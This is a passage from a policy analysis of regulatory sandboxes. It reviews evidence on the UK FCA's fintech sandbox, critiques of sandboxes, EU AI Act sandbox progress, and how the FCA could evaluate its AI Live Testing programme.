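The first two aims can conflict. If a trial exposes a dangerous fault and the bank abandons its chatbot, the sandbox has made customers safer, but an authority that counts only launches will record a failure. The FCA's first self-assessment had this weakness. Of the 50 firms the FCA had accepted, 41 had tested their products or were doing so, according to CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation*. Among those that completed testing in the first round, 90% were continuing towards a wider launch, but this figure doesn't show how many would have launched without the sandbox.

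### What happened to firms in the British sandbox

The best evidence comes from fintech (financial technology) and concerns investment. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied 56 young firms from the first five cohorts of the FCA's original sandbox, using records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019. Because the cohorts started at different times, the study could compare firms that had just entered with firms that would enter later.

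In an average quarter, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising any money. Entering the sandbox raised that chance by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. The amount raised grew by about 15%, or $700,000 for an average deal. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

The researchers also compared 54 of the firms with 158 that never entered, matching them by age, location, industry, stage of business and the chief executive's gender. The increase in money raised was again about 15%. By early 2022, roughly 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, against 60% of the others. Because the sample is small, the margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 14 points either way.

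Younger firms gained more than older ones, and the extra money came especially from foreign investors and investors new to the firm. This suggests that investors learned something from a firm's entry into the sandbox that they could not easily find out themselves. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law gained only about half as much, perhaps because they needed the FCA's advice less.

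The 15% figure is less solid than the finding of a higher chance of raising money. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and the researchers dealt with the zeros by adding one to every amount before taking its logarithm. A percentage calculated this way depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. But other statistical methods also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

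*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reached a different conclusion about the same sandbox. The study paired each of 38 sandbox firms with a fast-growing firm from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the others in 12.8%. But the sandbox firms had raised money in 19.6% of quarters before they entered and 16.2% afterwards, a drop that was not statistically significant. In a second comparison of 46 pairs, the sandbox firms had about twice as many employees as the others, but there was no clear sign that they grew after entry.

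Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mainly picked out better firms and did little to improve them. They attribute part of their disagreement with Cornelli and colleagues to the earlier study's method, which let the effect of entering the sandbox vary with a firm's age, location and chief executive. Both samples are also small enough that a moderate effect could appear in one and not the other.

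The second study found more encouraging results for firms outside the sandbox. In the second and third quarters after a firm entered, more companies started up in the same industry, and more of them raised money after a year. Competitors may have learned from the participant how the FCA would treat a new kind of product. But the link appeared only in some quarters, and the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow.

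### Why selection makes the results hard to read

A sandbox can look successful without helping firms if the regulator tends to admit those that were already more likely to survive. Suppose 100 firms apply, half of them strong, with an 80% chance of surviving, and half weak, with a 50% chance. The regulator admits 24 strong firms and six weak ones, and gives them no useful help. About 74% of the admitted firms would survive, against 61% of the rejected ones. That gap of about 13 percentage points is close to the one Cornelli and colleagues found.

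The example does not prove that selection explains the result, but the FCA did choose carefully, accepting 118 of 375 applicants. It looked for genuine innovation that would benefit consumers, which may also attract investors. Matching firms by age and industry cannot correct for differences in the quality of their ideas or teams.

Comparing early entrants with later ones avoids much of this problem, because the FCA chose them all, but timing can still bias the comparison. A firm may apply just when it is ready to expand, or put off raising money until it has been admitted. Its funding would then rise after entry even if the sandbox had no effect. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that entry was not random.

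Even if the sandbox caused the extra investment, that would not show that the products were safe. A chatbot that nudges customers into expensive overdrafts could attract investors because it is profitable, and the firm that sells it might survive for years. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to measure the sandbox's effects on consumers, competition or financial stability.

### The case against sandboxes

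Some critics see investors' confidence as part of the problem. Allen, who reviewed ten years of fintech sandboxes, accepts that taking part helps the participants but finds little evidence that it has helped the public. Admission may be taken as an endorsement, and Cornelli and colleagues could not rule this out. If investors and customers trust a product more than its test justifies, the extra money the firm raises is a sign of harm. Rejected competitors may also find it harder to raise money.

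Allen also fears *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to put an industry's interests before the public's. When staff spend months helping a firm, they mostly hear the firm's account of its technology. They may want the firm to succeed and be slow to share bad news about it with other regulators. They also learn nothing from a voluntary sandbox about firms that already comply, or about firms that insist the law does not apply to them.

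Canada's sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms are Allen's best example. The law professor Doug Sarro found that when the platforms' time in the sandbox ended, they still could not comply with securities law. The provincial regulators left the exemptions in place rather than close businesses that had many customers. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities or had done enough harm to draw public attention to their inaction.

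The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports the related criticism that sandboxes create an appearance of legitimacy without adequately addressing systemic risk. This criticism applies to most existing programmes, which test firms one at a time and so miss failures that firms share.

The Canadian problem came from waivers, which AI Live Testing does not grant. Capture and undeserved legitimacy are harder to avoid, since they can arise even when the authority only gives advice. Allen suggests that an *innovation hub*, an office that advises firms without supervising a trial, may do as much good for less money. A 2019 report for the United Nations, written with researchers at Cambridge, found that regulators did not need a live test to resolve most of the questions that came up in sandboxes.

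That is persuasive when a firm wants to know what the law means, but less so for the bank's chatbot, because neither the bank nor the regulator can learn from a meeting how often the chatbot misstates a fee or whether worried customers understand its answers.

### Signs that a sandbox is failing

Some failures are visible long before anyone can measure harm to customers, and the most obvious is a lack of applicants. By April 2025, Arizona's fintech sandbox had one participant and 13 former ones. An international network of regulators has run only one cross-border trial. It received 38 applications, of which nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing.

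Spain's AI pilot, by contrast, drew 44 applications for 12 places, according to *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025). Ahern nevertheless expects some companies to avoid the EU's sandboxes, because they would have to show trade secrets to an authority that also deals with their competitors, most laws would still apply in full, and they would leave without a presumption that their product complied. A large company may prefer to pay lawyers and follow a technical standard. An authority cannot tell from low numbers alone why companies stayed away, so it should also question those that enquired but never applied.

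Ahern also used public documents to survey how far the EU's member states had got by June 2025:

| Stage of preparation | Member states |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | Spain |
| Plans under way | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Intentions declared | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | 16 states, including France and Germany |

The groups add up to 26 states because Greece is missing. Some governments may have been planning in private, but the survey probably didn't understate progress by much. The Regulatory Review reports that only one of the 27 states had a working sandbox in May 2026.

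A shortage of expertise is one likely reason for the delay. In the 2019 report, nearly two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. An AI sandbox needs staff who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and who can work with the data protection, equality, consumer and competition authorities. Experience seems to help, since eight of the ten states furthest ahead in Ahern's survey had already run a fintech sandbox. Once a sandbox is open, the signs of weak expertise are long waits for answers, advice that only repeats the law, and test plans that the authority never changes.

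Companies may also look for the most lenient country. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) recommends joint sandboxes as a remedy, which would leave companies fewer schemes to choose from and let small authorities share their experts. The cross-border fintech trial suggests that joint schemes are hard to run, but its regulators had to apply different national rules, whereas the AI Act is the same law throughout the EU.

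A sandbox may attract many foreign applicants because its authority is quick and competent rather than lenient. A better test of leniency would be to send several authorities the same invented product with a serious flaw. If one authority admits it with few conditions and the others demand changes, companies will soon learn to apply to the lenient one.

Secrecy makes every other failure harder to detect. Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so either can keep an embarrassing result private. In *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?*, the German non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe proposes that companies agree, before entering a sandbox, to let the main findings be published. Under its proposal, all authorities would have to use one EU template with public and confidential parts, and the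 EU's information portal would make the results searchable and comparable.

This would correct a bias as well as provide more information. Suppose 12 companies finish their trials and four of the products fail. If the eight successful companies agree to publish but only one of the other four does, readers will see one failure in nine when the true rate is one in three. The proposal would probably deter some applicants, since Ahern already lists confidentiality among their worries. The public part could leave out source code, customers' data and weaknesses the company has not yet fixed, but it would have to include the failure itself.

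Regulators may publish the lessons from a sandbox and still never change the rules. The appliedAI Institute for Europe wants a fixed procedure for using those lessons in guidelines, impact assessments and amendments. An authority could show its progress by publishing a list of the legal questions that trials have raised, with the date and outcome of each. If most remain open after two years, the sandbox is probably helping its participants and few others. The Canadian regulators did respond to what they learned, but through exemptions for individual firms, so competitors ended up under different rules.

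A product may change after it leaves the sandbox. The authority could retest it on the trial's hidden questions after six and twelve months, and publish how many products still run on the version it tested.

### What the FCA's evaluation would have to contain

The FCA wants AI Live Testing to give firms the confidence to use AI in ways that drive growth and bring good outcomes for consumers and markets, and to help the regulator understand AI's risks and how to reduce them. When it publishes its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, confidence will be the easiest result to show and the least informative, because firms will probably say they liked months of free advice, and their confidence could be misplaced.

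The two cohorts had 15 places, which 14 firms filled because Scottish Widows took part twice. Averages over so few different products would mean little. The evaluation would be more useful as a set of 15 short case histories that included:

- how many firms applied for each cohort, and why the FCA turned the others down;
- the details that a good exit report would give, such as the number of cases and what the supplier withheld, plus who graded the cases and when the firm and the FCA agreed the pass mark;
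- each serious fault, who found it and what the firm did about it;
- any trial that paused, stopped or never reached customers;
- the time that the FCA, Advai and the firm spent;
- any rule or guidance that the FCA changed as a result, or decided to leave alone.

The record of faults would come closest to showing what the sandbox itself contributed. If the FCA listed the faults each firm had found in its own tests before entering, it could identify those found only during the trial. The firm might have found some of these later without help, but if an outside tester took a week to find a fault that the firm had missed for a year, that would be good evidence that the programme helped.

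The evaluation will come too soon to show whether the products stayed safe. The second cohort started testing only in April 2026, so by early 2027 its products will have had a few months of ordinary use at most. The FCA should promise a second report a year or two later. It should ask someone other than its own staff or Advai to write that report, because the FCA designed the programme, chose the firms and has already based guidance on the results.

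### Comparing admitted firms with rejected ones

Case histories cannot show what would have happened without the sandbox. To estimate that, the FCA needs to compare participants with rejected applicants that were about as good. The FCA has the names of rejected applicants but does not publish them, so Cornelli and colleagues could not identify these firms.

Suppose the FCA's panel scored every application out of 100 and admitted those with at least 70. A firm with 71 points is probably much like one with 69, so a later difference between firms just above and just below the cutoff would be more likely to come from the sandbox. Admitting the strongest applicants directly and drawing lots among those near the cutoff would be better still. This would weaken the complaint that the regulator picks winners, although the FCA would lose some control over the variety of the cohort.

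The FCA would have to collect the same data from participants and rejected firms. It watches participants more closely, so it will hear about more of their incidents even if their products are safer. Independent reviewers could instead grade a random sample of every firm's cases, if firms agreed to this when they applied. Some rejected firms will never launch and will therefore have no incidents, so the FCA should report launches separately. Others may read the published lessons and improve, which would narrow the gap between the groups because the sandbox had helped both.

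The greatest difficulty is the small number of firms. Suppose 20% of comparable products cause a serious incident in their first year and the sandbox halves this to 10%, an excellent result. A cohort of eight would have 0.8 incidents on average, and eight rejected firms would have 1.6. Even so, there is a 42% chance that the admitted firms would have at least as many incidents as the rejected ones. If the admitted firms had none, five of the eight rejected firms would need to have one for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test.

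The FCA would need about 200 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement. Admitting 200 firms to the sandbox, in two cohorts of eight firms a year, would take more than 12 years, even if every participant were a borderline case.

Comparing error rates requires fewer firms than comparing incidents, because every firm has an error rate and reviewers can measure it fairly precisely. Suppose the sandbox lowered a firm's error rate by one standard deviation, which is roughly the amount by which a typical firm differs from the average. About 17 firms in each group would be enough, or just over two cohorts. If the effect were half as large, the FCA would need about 64 in each group. Checking more conversations at the same eight firms would not make up for the small number of firms, because the firms may differ for reasons unrelated to the sandbox.

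The EU could gather evidence much faster. If 27 national sandboxes each admitted eight companies a year, they would have 216 participants between them after the first year. The authorities would have to score applicants the same way, keep track of those they narrowly rejected and use the same definition of a serious incident. The products would still vary a great deal, so the first results would show whether sandboxes help on average, but not which kind of product they help most.

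This comparison won't work for a systemic-risk cohort, because Britain has only one financial system. The authority could instead repeat the exercise a year later with a different planted fault and include several banks that did not take part in the first. If the experienced banks found the fault in two days and the newcomers took nine, the experienced banks probably learned something from the first exercise. If both groups took nine days, the authority would have reason to redesign the exercise before requiring any supplier to pay for another.
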